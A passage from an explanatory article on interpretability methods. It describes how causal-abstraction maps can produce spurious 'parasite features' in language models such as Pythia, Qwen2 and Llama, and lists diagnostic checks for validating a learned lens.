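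Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They proved that an invertible linear map can always produce one if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the first direction and the inputs within each group vary little. A rotation can too, but the groups must be further apart because a rotation can't magnify the difference between them.

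#### Cases in real models

Real models have no added neuron, so the team looked for existing directions that would serve the same purpose, using a rotation followed by a linear stretch of two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this map made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Qwen2-1.5B, it multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 at the best layer, compared with about 8 for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation alone reached about 13, which suggests that rotations may also find parasite features in practice.

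A second case, which had looked plausible, was the one that a person carries from the units to the tens when adding 27 and 64. An earlier benchmark had proposed that Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for this carry. Rotations had failed to find it, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. The team then showed that the same information could also be made to change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy, although no method of addition would require this.

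Removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found lowered Llama's accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs that subspace to add. This is strong evidence against the proposed variable at that location, but not conclusive, because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a missing one. The model may also represent the carry elsewhere, or non-linearly.

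In the third case, Llama read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and had to name the sentiment. The map made the topic, food or entertainment, appear to control the answer, and a swap made the intended sentiment about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The test used nouns and adjectives absent from training, so this parasite feature generalised to new words. Testing on held-out words therefore does not expose a parasite feature, although testing on held-out names did expose the lookup table in the random Pythia model.

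#### Looking at the whole plane

To make their main diagnostic plot, the team moved representations to points across the plane formed by the map's two stretched coordinates, ran the rest of the model at each point, and coloured the point by the resulting change in the output. They then plotted the unedited inputs on the same plane.

For a real factor, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, each input already lies in the region that produces its own output. For the parasite features, the two groups of inputs were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. In the example above, "the man" and "the woman" differ in gender, but both lie where n = −1, so they take the same verb.

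### What else stays fixed

The result in the gender example depends on the choice of c₂. Swapping g has no effect on the verb when the coordinates are g and n, but has a large effect when they are g and n − g. Both maps are invertible and show gender in the same coordinate.

Geiger and colleagues describe a similar pair of circuits for the matching task. In the first circuit, one variable records whether the first pair of inputs matches, another records whether the second pair matches, and the circuit compares the two to get the answer. The second circuit keeps the first variable but replaces the other with the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. An invertible map converts one circuit into the other. Changing the first variable while holding the other fixed changes the answer in the first circuit but not in the second, where the variable held fixed is the answer.

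The claim "the network uses thickness" is incomplete unless it specifies what stays fixed when thickness changes. In a lens, the other named factors and the residual stay fixed. Side information about the named factors leaves much of the residual undetermined, so two lenses with the same thickness coordinate can give different results in a swap test.

#### In defence of causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues point out that philosophers faced this problem long before neural networks. In the "triviality arguments", philosophers claimed that almost any physical system carries out almost any computation if one can freely choose how the system's states correspond to the computation's. One reply was to require that the causal relations also correspond. Geiger and colleagues develop this reply and accept that it leaves open which maps to allow. They argue that the best way to approach that question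 is through generalisation and prediction.

The evidence partly supports them. Testing on new names separated the trained Pythia model from the random one. But the sentiment result shows that new inputs aren't always enough, and that an explanation should also predict the results of new kinds of intervention. If Llama used the supposed carry variable, removing it should have damaged addition, but it didn't.

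Researchers also disagree about what counts as a spurious result. In an earlier dispute recounted in *Parasite Features*, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that a swap is misleading if it relies on a direction the network normally ignores. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a real factor can lie partly along such a direction. *Parasite Features* uses a different criterion, that the two directions must be causally unrelated. The paper acknowledges that this is hard to define in general, although it is easy to accept for gender and verb number.

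### Checks for a lens

Unlike DAS, training a lens only on labels and likelihood never rewards a change in the network's output, so it doesn't particularly favour attaching a factor to a steering direction. A prior with independent coordinates also helps. If gender (g) and verb number (n) are unrelated in the data, g and n − g have a correlation of about −0.71, so the prior favours g and n over g and n − g. The prior doesn't fully prevent mixing, because a non-linear lens can mix factors without changing the Gaussian, and correlated factors can make the prior favour a mixture. A user who fits many lenses and keeps the one with the strongest effect on the output also loses most of the advantage over DAS.

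#### An untrained network

The first check is to fit the same lens, with the same labels and number of layers, to a copy of the network with random weights. If the readout and the swaps work equally well there, the scores are no evidence that the network learned to represent or use the factor.

Such a result doesn't show that the trained network ignores the factor. Random layers preserve a lot of information about their input, and a simple factor such as background colour may be easy to read both before and after training. A low score on the random network is evidence against a lookup table but not against a parasite feature, because training may have created the steering direction that a parasite feature needs.

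#### Accuracy at each level of complexity

A single score from a large lens is hard to interpret. It is more informative to start with a rotation, add coupling layers one at a time, and record readout accuracy and IIA at each step for both the trained and the random network. A factor that a rotation finds only in the trained network has better support than one that takes eight coupling layers to find and appears in both networks.

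These curves can't provide a cut-off. The parabola factor would fail the test with a rotation and pass it with one coupling layer, even in a network that uses it. The simplest map also isn't necessarily the right one, as the results for rotations in GPT-2 Medium suggest.

#### New combinations of factors

A user can leave all thick sevens out of the lens's training data, then use the lens to give a thin seven the thickness of a thick three and check whether the network still classifies the resulting representation as a seven. A lens that has memorised particular examples should fail this test. Random splits are a weaker test because the same digits, names or chairs appear in both the training and test data, and the random Pythia model passed a test in which only the sentences were new.

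Success doesn't rule out a parasite feature or a confound also present in the test set, such as a background that all photographs of a species share. Failure is ambiguous too, because the lens may have had too few examples.

#### Edits that stay near real data

The map in the theorem depends on points that no real input produces, so it makes sense to check whether real inputs could produce the edited representations. Swapping factor values between real examples is safer than choosing extreme values, but it may still create a combination that is absent from the data, such as a woman with a beard.

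The lens's own likelihood is a poor guide to whether the network would produce an edited z. If the prior treats the groups as independent, swapping a group between two typical examples usually gives a point that is also typical under the prior, even if the network never produces anything like it. Comparing the edited z with its nearest real neighbours, using distances in the original representation, provides a check that doesn't rely on the lens.

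An edit that stays close to real data is better evidence about how the network normally behaves. It can still be misleading, because the edited representation may be one the network normally produces for different inputs. For example, the swap could move the representation of "the man" to where those of plural subjects normally lie.

#### Removing the factor

If a network needs a factor for a task, removing the factor should lower its accuracy. With a linear lens, a user can delete the relevant directions from z, as *Parasite Features* did for addition, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting random directions. Setting the lens coordinate to its average instead can also change other factors. In the gender example, setting c₁ to 0 while holding c₂ fixed moves n from −1 to 0 for "the man". The model would then seem to need gender, when accuracy had actually dropped because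 the edit disturbed verb number.

A non-linear lens has no fixed direction to delete, but a user can still vary any two lens coordinates over a grid, map each point back to a representation, run the network on it and plot the outputs on a plane. If the unedited examples lie in regions that match their own outputs, it is more likely that the network uses the factor. The plot shows only two coordinates at a time, so it can hide an effect that depends on a third, such as one in the residual.
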